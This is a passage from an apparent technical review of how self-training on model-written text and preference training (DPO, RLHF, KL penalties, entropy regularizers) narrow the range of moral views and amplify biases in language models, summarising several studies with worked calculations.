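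Weighting a distribution by its own probabilities squares them, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does, so a view with a 1% share would fall to about 0.01% in a single generation. Real fine-tuning is probably far less severe. But if a model learns even slightly faster from text it already finds likely, this acts as selection, even without a scorer or a low temperature. Kovač and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their Wikipedia chains, where models may have learned more from synthetic paragraphs than from human ones.

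Wang and colleagues also tested three remedies, which they call Overfitting, Preservation and Accumulation. In the 2024 preprint, they concluded that Preservation and Accumulation mitigate the growth in bias and model collapse. In the peer-reviewed version of *Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), they wrote of the same three remedies that "bias amplification persists even when model collapse is mitigated". Both statements can be true if a remedy slows the growth in bias without ending it, but the later one is much less encouraging about keeping old data. In both versions, they report that separate sets of neurons drive bias amplification and model collapse. If that holds beyond GPT-2, a remedy that keeps text fluent may not keep it balanced.

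GPT-2's output moved right, while that of Kovač and colleagues' newer models moved to the centre and left, although both teams used balanced human text in at least some runs. The starting model may matter as much as the human data. If so, human texts would have to overcome the model's initial tendencies in every generation to preserve a rare moral position.

### Stereotypes in biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, make the stronger claim that social bias grows before the usual measures show any sign of a problem. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, and then for five rounds on biographies it had written itself. In the recursive setting, each round continued from the previous model. In the iterative setting, each round started again from an earlier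 model, and only the synthetic text carried over. Both settings discarded the previous round's synthetic data.

The model wrote the synthetic biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of a human biography. In few-shot generation, it was given three human biographies and wrote a new one.

To measure bias, the researchers showed the model human-written biographies that it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the right profession and a fixed alternative. For each profession, they subtracted the model's success rate on women's biographies from its rate on men's. The equal-opportunity gap is the root mean square of these 28 differences. With seeded generation in the recursive setting, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4 percentage points in five rounds, while perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6.

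Attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the increase in the squared gaps. When choosing between "attorney" and "paralegal", the model recognized male attorneys 49 points more often than female ones by the last round, up from 21 at the start. When choosing between "nurse" and "physician", it recognized female nurses 43 points more often than male ones by the last round, up from 9.

The improvement in perplexity is weak evidence that the model was healthy. Proskurina and colleagues calculated perplexity on data from the same round, so in the synthetic runs it measures how well the model predicted its predecessor's text. That text gets more predictable when a model's output becomes less varied. Perplexity also fell to 12.0 in a control where the model trained repeatedly on the same human biographies, presumably because it was memorizing them.

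MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%, is more informative. The table shows MMLU scores alongside the gap for the recursive setting and the control. Round 0 is the model after its first training on human biographies. The control ran for four more rounds.

| Round | Gap, seeded | MMLU, seeded | Gap, few-shot | MMLU, few-shot | Gap, human only | MMLU, human only |
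|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 11.3 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 | – | – |

The first-round results support the claim. With either kind of synthetic text, the gap rose by about three points while MMLU scores barely changed. The gap did not rise in the control. In the iterative setting, it also rose in the first round, to 17.5 with seeded generation and 16.4 with few-shot generation.

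After that, the order is less clear. With seeded generation, the gap stayed flat for two rounds while MMLU dropped by more than six points, and the largest jump in the gap came afterwards. Most of the MMLU drop also occurred in the control, so it seems to come from repeated training on biographies rather than from the text being synthetic. With few-shot generation, the gap rose, then fell back almost to its starting value. By then the model scored no better than chance on MMLU, and its accuracy on the professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. A small gap is not always a good sign, because a model that can no longer tell professions apart may treat men and women more equally for that reason alone.

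The iterative runs are better evidence for a lasting effect. After five rounds their gaps were 17.9 and 18.9, and MMLU scores had fallen by only three to five points. But Proskurina and colleagues report no error ranges, and the gaps for some individual professions vary widely. Within five rounds of the seeded recursive run, the gap for the profession "fashion and other models" went from 7 points in men's favour to 21 in women's, then to 24 in men's.

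None of the runs trained on whole human biographies alongside synthetic ones, so they did not test accumulation or anchoring. In seeded generation, the 30 human-written tokens that opened each biography made up nearly half of it on average, but the gap still grew. An opening such as "She received her degree" usually reveals the person's gender, and the model then writes what follows from it. Human text may therefore do little to preserve an association that the model completes. The same could apply to a moral view if people's questions stay in the training data while the model writes all the answers.

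### Traits that persisted or faded

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) provide the main counter-evidence in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* ("idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further). They gave models one of seven traits and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. The traits included sycophancy, hopelessness, cynicism about human nature, superstitious optimism, a mystical and effusive tone they call "bliss", and pessimism about Nvidia's share price. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions per trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a run as amplification if, from the fourth cycle on, the score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

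In two of the three training methods, every cycle restarted from the original model, so only the synthetic text passed from one cycle to the next. Fine-tuning on free-form documents, a rough stand-in for pretraining on the web, produced amplification in 12 of 270 trials. Fine-tuning on chat answers produced amplification in a few configurations, and it disappeared with small changes. In one case, superstitious optimism grew with 24 initial examples and faded almost to nothing with 26.

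They also tried to reproduce cases of amplification in the chat setting. With the same first model but new random seeds, 43 of 170 attempts succeeded, 36 of them for hopelessness. With a retrained first model, one of 170 succeeded. When a trait grew, the text usually became incoherent, and some models repeated apologies or produced only emojis.

The third method, DPO, gave a different result. After the first cycle, Roe and colleagues treated the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's answers as rejected, then continued training the latest model. Superstitious optimism and the blissful tone grew reliably across many settings, and the answers remained fairly coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. When each cycle started again from the original model, this growth nearly always disappeared. The researchers conclude that continual preference training is the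 main danger and advise developers to limit how many rounds build on one another.

These findings conflict less with those of Wang and colleagues than they first appear to. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, each generation of GPT-2 was fine-tuned from the previous one and always generated its most likely text, and the model moved in a direction it already leaned. Roe and colleagues implanted traits that the original model mostly lacked, so their chain began away from the model's usual behaviour and tended to move back towards it. Proskurina and colleagues' biographies fit this account less well, because the gap before any fine-tuning was 10.3 and the training moved it further away.

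### When fading is bad news

Roe and colleagues present the fading as good for safety, which it is if the trait is sycophancy or dangerous financial advice. But the same training loop can also remove a trait that is unusual but harmless. If people who hold the starvation position wrote the original examples, and the model returned to its usual answers within six cycles, that would be value narrowing.

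A minority view would probably do worse than the traits in these experiments, because every example in the first training set displayed the trait and the model had no other new material to learn from. A view with a 1% share of 1,000 examples would appear in ten, and the model would learn something else from the other 990. More data helped. With enough initial examples and 250 or 1,000 synthetic answers per cycle, the blissful tone held steady, in some runs for 20 cycles. This fits the theory of drift, but these larger sets still consisted entirely of output from a model with the trait.

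Hopelessness also took hold abruptly. Going from 14 to 16 initial examples moved the model from the 5% threshold for showing the trait to the 40% threshold, and two more examples took it past 80%. If views behave like this, a model does not express them in proportion to their share of the data, and a position might survive well at 5% of the data but almost vanish at 2%. The formulas for accumulation and anchoring assume a constant retention factor, so they would then overestimate how well the rarest views survive.

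The scoring would also miss a minority view. If 1% of answers fully expressed a position and the rest did not express it, those answers would add about one point to an average on a 100-point scale, far below the 15 points that counted as a change.

Continual DPO can push a rare view either way, and a small calculation shows why. It is an illustration, not a result from Roe and colleagues. DPO has a setting, β, that penalizes moving away from the model each round starts from. Suppose β = 1 and training runs until it reaches its optimum. If the preferred answers come from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, the new model's probability for an answer is proportional to

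p_latest × (p_latest / p_original)

Each round therefore doubles the difference in log-odds between the latest model and the original. Suppose the original model expresses the starvation position in 1% of its answers, and the share in the latest model has fallen to 0.9% by chance. Five rounds later, it is about 0.03%. If the share had instead risen to 1.1% by chance, it would be about 18% after five rounds. When every round starts from the original model, the first factor becomes p_original, the two cancel, and the share stays at 0.9% or 1.1%. Actual training stops well short of the optimum, so the real changes would be slower. But the calculation agrees with what Roe and colleagues observed, and it shows how this procedure can turn an accidental difference into a large one.

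Starting again from the original model avoids that problem, but later models then return to the original model's range of views. Restarting will not bring back a position that the original model rarely expresses.

### The missing experiment

None of the four teams knew how common each position was in the human data and also tracked how that changed under both replacement and accumulation. An experiment that did this would be fairly small by this field's standards.

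The experiment would begin with human answers to perhaps ten moral questions, such as whether eating animals is wrong, each labelled with the position it takes. Researchers would fix the share of one position at 5% in some datasets and 1% in others. The position that is rare in half of the chains would be common in the other half. If a position loses ground only when it is rare, rarity is the cause. If it loses ground in both cases, the model or the sampling method disfavours its content. Kovač and colleagues varied the mixture of left and right in this way, which revealed an asymmetry they would otherwise have missed.

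The chains would compare replacement, accumulation, 10% human data and 50% human data. Each regime would run with three ways of producing the synthetic text: sampling at a temperature of 1, sampling at 0.7, and keeping the better of two answers according to a reward model. Proskurina and colleagues' control was useful, so the design would also include chains that train only on human text for the same number of rounds, making 13 conditions. Running each condition five times in both role assignments gives 130 chains for one starting share. Kovač and colleagues ran more than 1,600 chains in a project of about 10,000 GPU-hours. Each repetition should also retrain the first model, because Roe and colleagues' results depended so much on it.

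The formulas from the earlier illustrations predict clear differences in the share of a model's answers that would express a 5% view after ten generations. The table gives these shares, assuming that each synthetic batch under accumulation is as large as the original data and that the retention factor s stays constant.

| Training data | s = 1 | s = 0.8 | s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 5% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
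| 50% human | 5% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| Accumulate | 5% | 2.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% human | 5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Replace | 5% | 0.4% | Almost 0% |

For a view that starts at 5%, distinguishing accumulation from 50% human data at s = 0.8 would take about 9,400 answers from each condition, with a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. For a view that starts at 1%, it would take about 48,000. It is therefore more practical to start with the 5% datasets. The 1% datasets would show whether s falls as a view gets rarer, in which case the rarest views would lose more than predicted in the table.

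The researchers should compare each model's answers with the human share, because a comparison with the first generation would hide what the first round of training removes. They should also count how often the position appears in all the answers the model writes and in those the filter keeps. The first count shows how well the model learned the view, and the second shows what selection did to it. Poor learning and loss in selection need different remedies. A judge model from a different model family could label the answers, after the researchers test it on texts that people wrote to express the rare position.

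Measuring steerability would also take little extra work. So would measuring perplexity on human text that no model has trained on, to see whether perplexity stays flat while the rare position disappears.

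## Where post-training narrows views in traced models

Comparing one generation of a model with the next shows how much the model changed, but not which part of its training changed it. Each generation goes through pretraining and then several stages of post-training, and a developer who wants to keep old data or add human data has to choose a stage for it. Three research teams have tested checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, from within a single generation.

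### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Apart from the base model itself, they belong to three lines that all descend from it:

- **Think** models reason at length before they answer. Their fine-tuning data consists of about 2.3 million reasoning traces and answers from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- **Instruct** models answer directly. Their line starts from the fine-tuned Think model and continues on about 2.2 million examples from several sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
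- **RL-Zero** models skip fine-tuning and DPO. They go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The Think and Instruct lines both go through DPO and then the same kind of reinforcement learning. The researchers name models, not people, as the sources for both fine-tuning sets.

Each checkpoint generated 16 answers per prompt at temperature 0.6, on 15 tasks ranging from arithmetic to story writing. The table shows how much the embedding distance between answers changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the tasks.

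| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line's 38% loss at fine-tuning is a net figure, because its starting point had already lost 62% and training on the broader data restored a median of 40% of that loss. DPO then removed almost as much again, so the two lines finished at about the same level. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determines when and how sharply variety falls, but perhaps not how low it ends up.

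They advise developers who value variety to draw fine-tuning answers from many models instead of one or two. The comparison cannot show that the number of sources caused the difference, because the Instruct data also leaves out reasoning traces and adds other kinds of task, and Instruct training began from a model that had already narrowed. Schaffelder and Gatt's experiment, which varied the sources more directly, found a small effect in the same direction.

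RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but the quality of its outputs was low. Its models solved 50% to 61% of grade-school arithmetic problems at the first attempt, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct, and a judge model rated their stories no better than the base model's. Most of the RL-Zero variants were trained with rewards for mathematics, code or following instructions, so their results are little evidence of what happens when a reward reflects raters' opinions.

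Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers narrowed because the models wrote out their reasoning. When they made the models skip this step, accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on tasks with checkable answers, but the variety of answers did not meaningfully recover. The narrowing is in the models' weights, so users cannot undo it by switching the reasoning off.

### Words, meanings and contradictions

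In the story-writing task, the trained models used more varied language, but their stories resembled each other more. In the Think line, word variety rose from 0.23 to 0.80 on the EAD scale, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The effective number of different stories among the 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6. The judge still preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Part of the rise in word variety may be an artefact, because base models often repeat themselves at low temperatures, which would have lowered the starting score.

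For stories, the Think line had a contradiction score of 1.12 and the Instruct line 1.02, where anything above 1 means net contradiction. Elsewhere the paper reports that Instruct scored below 1 on creative tasks, which does not fit its own figure. Contradictions mean little in fiction, because two versions of a story can contradict each other just by having different plots, such as one where the captain survives and one where he drowns.

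The results are more informative on PRISM's questions about values. The Think line's embedding distance fell by 78% on these questions, one of its steepest losses, but its contradiction score stayed above 1. The Instruct line's score dropped below 1, which Karouzos and colleagues interpret as a loss of variety in stance as well as form. That is plausible, though largely unrelated sentences can also produce a score slightly below 1.

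The researchers could not tell whether the Think line's contradictions reflect several positions or incoherence, or which perspectives had disappeared. It is also unclear how much of the 78% was worth keeping. On six tasks with checkable answers, they separated the variety lost by dropping wrong answers from the variety lost among correct ones. In a test of instruction following, 83% of the lost variety was among correct answers, but on one set of programming problems it was less than 10%. Moral questions have no answer key, so nobody can make this split for PRISM. Base models often produce off-topic text, and the judge preferred the trained models' PRISM answers more than 80% of the time. The variety lost on PRISM could be mostly moral positions or mostly off-topic text.

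### Which stage sets a model's stances

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) directly labelled the positions in a model's answers. They used 550 questions from PRISM, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion and immigration, and had a model answer each one five times at checkpoints throughout post-training. GPT-4o then rated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these ratings and agreed with 92%.

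The team fine-tuned each of four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, the smallest Llama model's neutral share rose by 38 percentage points with WildChat, mostly within the first 9% of the training steps. With Alpaca, its neutral share rose by only one point and its supportive share by 15.

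These shifts match the datasets. The same labelling method classed 72% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones as supportive. Because the base model was the same, this comparison is better evidence than the Olmo one that fine-tuning data shapes which views a model expresses. Neither dataset was meant to teach values. People wrote the questions in WildChat, but Bhatia and colleagues trace its neutrality to GPT-3.5, which answered them.

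A neutral label can apply both to an answer that sets out four positions and to one that declines to discuss any. The three categories are also too coarse to show the loss of a rare view such as the starvation position.

Next, the team trained the fine-tuned models on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and compared the algorithms PPO, DPO and SimPO. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a standard RLHF method, and the team used it with the usual penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. SimPO is a variant of DPO that drops the comparison with the fine-tuned model and largely stops adjusting once the preferred answer leads by a set margin.

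Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training on these datasets causes "minimal to no value drift". They explain that the preferred and rejected answers usually take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style, which gives a model little signal to change its stances. Their figures for UltraFeedback fit this conclusion less well. On climate change, SimPO raised the supportive share by 27 points and PPO by 20, both more than Alpaca had done on immigration, while DPO moved about 10 points from neutral to opposed. These changes are mostly smaller than the one WildChat produced, but they are not negligible, and they show that the choice of algorithm can determine which side gains.

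To give the algorithms a clearer signal, the team had another model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. In one version of the data the supporting answer was the preferred one, and in the other the labels were reversed. The algorithms again behaved differently on identical data:

- PPO hardly moved the smallest Llama model on immigration. Support changed by 0 points in one version and by −2 in the other. Weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts.
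- DPO raised support by 53 points when the data favoured it, since the fine-tuned model already leaned that way. When the data favoured opposition, which the model rarely expressed, it moved only part of the way and opposition did not become its main stance.
- SimPO raised support by 15 points when the data favoured it.

According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO's training signal is strongest when the fine-tuned model already gives the preferred answer a high probability. Preference pairs that favour a rare view, such as the starvation position, would therefore have the least effect on the models least likely to express it, where the pairs are most needed.

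### Average stances and variety on a single question

DPO reduced the Instruct line's variety by 23% of the base model's level, even though preference training seems to barely change stances. Both findings can be true because the studies measure different things. Bhatia and colleagues average stances over all the questions on a topic, whereas Karouzos and colleagues compare answers to the same question.

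Suppose a fine-tuned model answers each of ten immigration questions neutrally 70% of the time and supportively 30%. After DPO, it always answers seven neutrally and the other three supportively. The topic average is still 70 to 30, but no question now gets more than one kind of answer. We don't know whether this happened in either study. Part of the fall in the Olmo models could also come from answers settling into the same format without changing stance.

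The distinction matters for self-training. If a model generates a large dataset with one answer per question, a view that it expresses 1% of the time on every question will still appear somewhere in the data. But if the model always gives the same answer to a given question, the dataset will contain only the views it gives as its answer to at least one question.

### Where an anchor has to go

Value Drifts gives fairly clear evidence that human text would do most to protect a model's default distribution in the fine-tuning set, specifically as answers to contested questions. A developer could keep 90% human text in pretraining and still have the model's stances determined by model-written answers in fine-tuning. Keeping human questions is not enough either, as WildChat shows. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Engels and others that reached a similar conclusion about the safety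 behaviour of Google's Gemini, which suggests that the pattern is not limited to small open models.

Anchoring at this stage takes few human answers because few examples deal with any one question. In the earlier case of a fine-tuning set with 100 examples about eating animals, keeping 90% of a view's original share would require 64 human answers if the retention factor were 0.8. But if those 64 were a random sample of human opinion, there would be a 53% chance that none expressed a given position held by 1% of people. At this scale, developers have to choose answers that cover the positions.

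Broader fine-tuning data restored much of the variety in Olmo's Instruct line, but this gain had disappeared by the end of post-training. If the same happens to moral positions, the effect of fine-tuning data meant to preserve a range of views would also need protecting during preference training. Nobody has tested this with human answers, because the sources named for both Olmo sets were models.

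### Training a model towards one side

Dierking and colleagues studied what happens to the opposing view when training favours one side. They used the 2,953 questions of CDEval, a benchmark that GPT-4 wrote and student researchers reviewed. The questions cover six cultural dimensions from the work of Geert Hofstede, a psychologist who compared values across countries. One dimension runs from comfort with uncertainty to a preference for clear structure, and one of its questions is whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open.

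For each dimension, they trained one copy of each model towards each side, making 12 runs per model. The models were GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. All three went through supervised fine-tuning. GPT-4.1 mini also went through DPO, and Llama 3.1 through RLHF. The team tested the models on questions held out of training, including every question about work and family.

The table shows the average results for Llama 3.1 under supervised fine-tuning. A judge model assigned the free-form scores, which run from 1 to 7. A score of 4 is balanced, and a 7 fully expresses the trained side (in the default row) or the requested side (in the steering row).

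| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when told to | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Identifies which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Default in free-form answers | 4.0 | 6.1 | 5.4 |
| Following instructions in free-form answers | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6.6 |

The model's default view shifted first. In free-form answers, it had moved halfway from balanced to the trained extreme after 48 training updates, roughly a tenth of the first pass through the data. By then, a model told to argue for the opposite side still scored 5.9, down from 6.3. By update 1,314 that score had fallen to 4.9, so the answers leaned only slightly towards the requested side. Steerability fell much faster on the multiple-choice test, where only 27% of questions were steerable after 48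 updates.

Under DPO, models with similar default answers also differed in steerability. GPT-4.1 mini's default answers moved almost completely to the trained side at every setting. More than 80% of the questions remained steerable with the strongest penalty for moving away from the starting model, but fewer than 25% did with the weakest. A developer who checks only default answers would miss this difference.

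Dierking and colleagues tested whether the models had lost steerability because they could no longer recognize which side an answer expressed. They trained the final Llama models on questions that described one side and asked which answer expressed it, with no instructions to adopt a side. Steerability recovered from almost nothing to 95% and the default mostly stayed the same, though in one of the 12 runs the model chose the trained side on only 35% of questions afterwards. The researchers caution that some of the recovery could be transfer between similar tasks, because the recognition prompts closely resemble the steering prompts. In one run, only 21% of the free-form answers were valid after the extra training.

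The team repeated the experiment on survey questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, on which two groups such as very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans disagree. Steerability was already low, at 46% for politics and 42% for religion. One-sided training cut it to 31% and 32%, and recognition training then raised it to 66% and 78%. The religion test had only 50 questions.

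Each setting had a single run, so the size of random variation is unknown. The experiment also exaggerates what happens in a normal product, because a normal product's training data covers many values at once and seldom pushes so consistently in one direction.

### When a quarter of the raters disagree

In RLHF runs closer to ordinary practice, Dierking and colleagues flipped the preference on 25% or 45% of the training questions, as if a minority of raters held the opposite view. At the weakest penalty, models trained with 25% flipped chose the majority's side on 93% of held-out questions, compared with 92% when the raters were unanimous. With 45% flipped, the figure was 70%.

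The minority disappeared because the reward model learned which side usually won and scored that side's answer higher on nearly every question. The optimum of the RLHF objective multiplies the odds of the favoured side by exp(βΔ), where Δ is the gap in reward and β is larger when the KL penalty is weaker. In the 75/25 reward models, the typical gap was about 0.1, so at β = 50 the multiplier is e⁵, or about 148. A model that began evenly split would give the minority's answer less than 1% of the time, although a quarter of the raters preferred it.

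This seems to contradict Bhatia and colleagues, whose PPO runs hardly moved on one-sided data. The strength of the penalty probably explains much of the difference. At β = 5, the strongest penalty Dierking and colleagues tried, the default also stayed near its starting point. Bhatia and colleagues saw larger shifts when they relaxed their penalty. A strong penalty keeps the model close to its fine-tuned state, including any narrowing that fine-tuning caused. Dierking and colleagues propose a form of distribution matching, in which a second penalty holds the default to a stated mix of views.

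### Whether the loss repeats

Each of the three studies covers a single round of post-training. Together they provide good evidence that the composition of the fine-tuning data matters, but none of them tests a finished model writing the data for its successor, so they cannot show whether the narrowing compounds from one model to the next.

If every generation cut variety as sharply as the Think line's fine-tuning did, 38% would remain after one generation, 14% after two and 5% after three. But most of the loss might happen only once. The Think line's variety changed very little in the stages after fine-tuning, and Karouzos and colleagues describe a floor that both lines reached. Roe and colleagues found that implanted traits rarely grew when each cycle restarted from the original model, which also suggests a one-time loss. However, rare positions could keep disappearing even if the embedding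 distance between the remaining answers stayed the same.

The fine-tuned Instruct model is the closest these studies come to a second generation. It started from a narrowed model and regained variety, but its new data came from other models. A direct test would collect the finished Think model's answers to its own fine-tuning prompts, train the base model on them, and repeat. Bhatia and colleagues' labelling method would need only 2,750 answers per checkpoint to track common stances, but many more to track a rare one.

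Steerability would matter when a model trains on its own outputs because developers could ask it to write the positions its default answers leave out. The results from one-sided training suggest doing this with free-form prompts and an early checkpoint. After strong preference training, a model may no longer recognize the position it is asked to write.

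## Entropy bonuses, GFlowNets and regularizers that keep preference proportions

In the RLHF runs by Dierking and colleagues, a position that a quarter of the raters preferred almost disappeared from the model's answers. Much of this narrowing comes from the training goal, so a model that met the goal perfectly would still lose the position. Several research teams have therefore changed the goal, mostly so that a model gives competing answers in proportion to how many people prefer them.

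### Why preference training narrows

RLHF with a KL penalty looks for the distribution over answers, π, that has the largest value of

Σ π(y) r(y) − (1/β) × KL(π‖π_base)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π_base is the model before RLHF, and β sets how much the reward counts relative to the penalty. Many papers instead use β for the weight of the penalty, so their β of 0.1 is a β of 10 here.

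To find the best π, define a candidate

π*(y) = π_base(y) × exp(β r(y)) / Z

where Z is the sum that makes the probabilities total 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = (1/β) × [ln π*(y) − ln π_base(y) + ln Z]. With this in place of r(y), the base model cancels out of the objective, which becomes

(1/β) × [ln Z − KL(π‖π*)]

Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is largest when the divergence is zero, which means π = π*. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives the same identity. Researchers call π* an exponential tilt of the base model. Under it, the ratio between any two answers is

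π*(a)/π*(b) = π_base(a)/π_base(b) × exp(β × (r(a) − r(b)))

The table shows the effect of a reward gap of 0.1 as β grows.

| β | Favoured answer, if both began at 50% | Disfavoured view, if it began at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.91% |
| 10 | 73% | 0.37% |
| 50 | 99.3% | 0.007% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 0.00005% |

For a rare view, the retention factor s is about exp(−βΔ), where Δ is the reward gap. At β = 50, a gap of less than 0.005 is enough to reduce s to the 0.8 used in the earlier illustrations.

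*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) concludes that the best solution to this objective often puts nearly all the probability on one cluster of answers, or mode, so more computing power or better data would not help. The paper gives two reasons. First, an answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. At β = 1,000, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better of two answers more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other, even if the base model gave them equal probability. Second, answers with equal rewards keep the base model's ratio at every β, so a good answer that began as rare stays rare. *SAGE* (2026) makes the same point about unusual but correct solutions to reasoning problems.

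In one experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for each. All but one of the runs with ordinary KL penalties ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The formula predicts that the base model's ratio would be preserved, so unless that ratio was already extreme, training itself must have narrowed the outputs.

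*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. This is consistent with the argument above, because the paper defines collapse as some answer having a probability of exactly zero. The tilt never lowers the probability of an answer the base model can give to zero, but it can lower it to 1 in 10⁴³, so in practice the model would never express that view.

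### Preference collapse

Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers a to b is e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)). The reward gap, r(a) − r(b), is then the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers a. If 60% of raters prefer a, the gap is ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405, and RLHF multiplies the base model's odds of producing a rather than b by 1.5^β. Starting from even odds, the model's split between a and b becomes 60/40 at β = 1 and about 98/2 at β = 10.

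Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put the usual range of β at 10 to 100 in this notation. At β = 10, an 80/20 split among raters becomes a split of 99.9999% to 0.0001% in the model's outputs. DPO has the same optimum, so it gives the same result.

Setting β to 1 does not solve the problem, because the trained model keeps the base model's leaning. If the base model gives the majority answer 90% of the time and raters split 60/40, RLHF at β = 1 produces a 93/7 split. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this bias persists even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, the base model gives one answer almost no probability compared with the other, and the trained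 model practically ignores the people who prefer it.

To see how common this is, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. The base models very often gave nearly all the probability to one answer in the pair, whereas the reward models' preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is partly responsible. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so if a model gives each token a probability of about one in five, an answer ten tokens longer is roughly ten million times less likely. A huge ratio between two texts may therefore depend much more on their lengths than on the positions they express.

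### The entropy bonus and preference matching

The entropy of a distribution, H(π) = −Σ π(y) ln π(y), is larger when the probability is spread over more answers. The KL penalty already contains it, since

−KL(π‖π_base) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π_base(y)

The second term favours text that the base model finds likely. An entropy bonus alone omits that term and maximizes Σ π(y) r(y) + αH(π), where α is the weight of the bonus. The best solution is then π(y) proportional to exp(r(y)/α), which does not depend on the base model's probabilities.

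The weight of the entropy bonus still matters, because a small bonus exaggerates reward gaps exactly as a small KL penalty does, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out. With α = 0.1, a 60/40 split becomes 98/2. Slocum and colleagues note that entropy bonuses in reinforcement learning tend to be orders of magnitude smaller than the ones they consider.

Xiao and colleagues worked out which regularizer would reproduce the raters' proportions exactly. They began with a general term R(π) that depends only on an answer's probability and maximized Σ πᵢ(rᵢ + R(πᵢ)), subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. At the maximum, a small shift of probability from one answer to another must gain nothing, so

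rᵢ + R(πᵢ) + πᵢR′(πᵢ) = the same constant for every answer

The target is πᵢ = e^rᵢ / Σ e^rⱼ, which means rᵢ = ln πᵢ + a constant. The condition therefore becomes R(π) + πR′(π) = −ln π + a constant. The left side is the derivative of πR(π), and integrating both sides gives

R(π) = −ln π + C₁ + C₂/π

The two constants do not affect the solution. The average of −ln π is the entropy, so the preference-matching regularizer is an entropy bonus with a weight of 1. With raters split 60/40, the reward gap of 0.405 balances the difference between −ln 0.6 and −ln 0.4, so the best solution is 60/40 whatever the base model preferred.

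Xiao and colleagues want this property only for prompts without a single correct answer, which is where moral questions belong.

The method failed when applied directly to language models. After preference-matching training, OPT-1.3B no longer wrote natural sentences, and its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model had not learned to score them reliably, so the entropy bonus spread probability over nonsense. A revised version applies the bonus only to answers to which the base model assigns a high enough probability, and applies the ordinary KL penalty to the rest.

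They trained both models on a public dialogue dataset with 112,000 training examples. They measured the gap between each model's preferences and the reward model's with a KL divergence over pairs of sampled answers, where 0 is a perfect match. The revised method lowered the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, which is an improvement but still far from a match. The Llama answers also grew from 108 to 254 tokens on average, but they were not clearly more varied, since their entropy, as the paper measures it, fell from 1.05 to 0.79.

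These experiments measure agreement with a reward model on general dialogue, not the moral or political positions in the answers. If the reward model wrongly estimates how many people hold a view, a language model that matches it perfectly reproduces the error.

### Separating variety from the base model's influence

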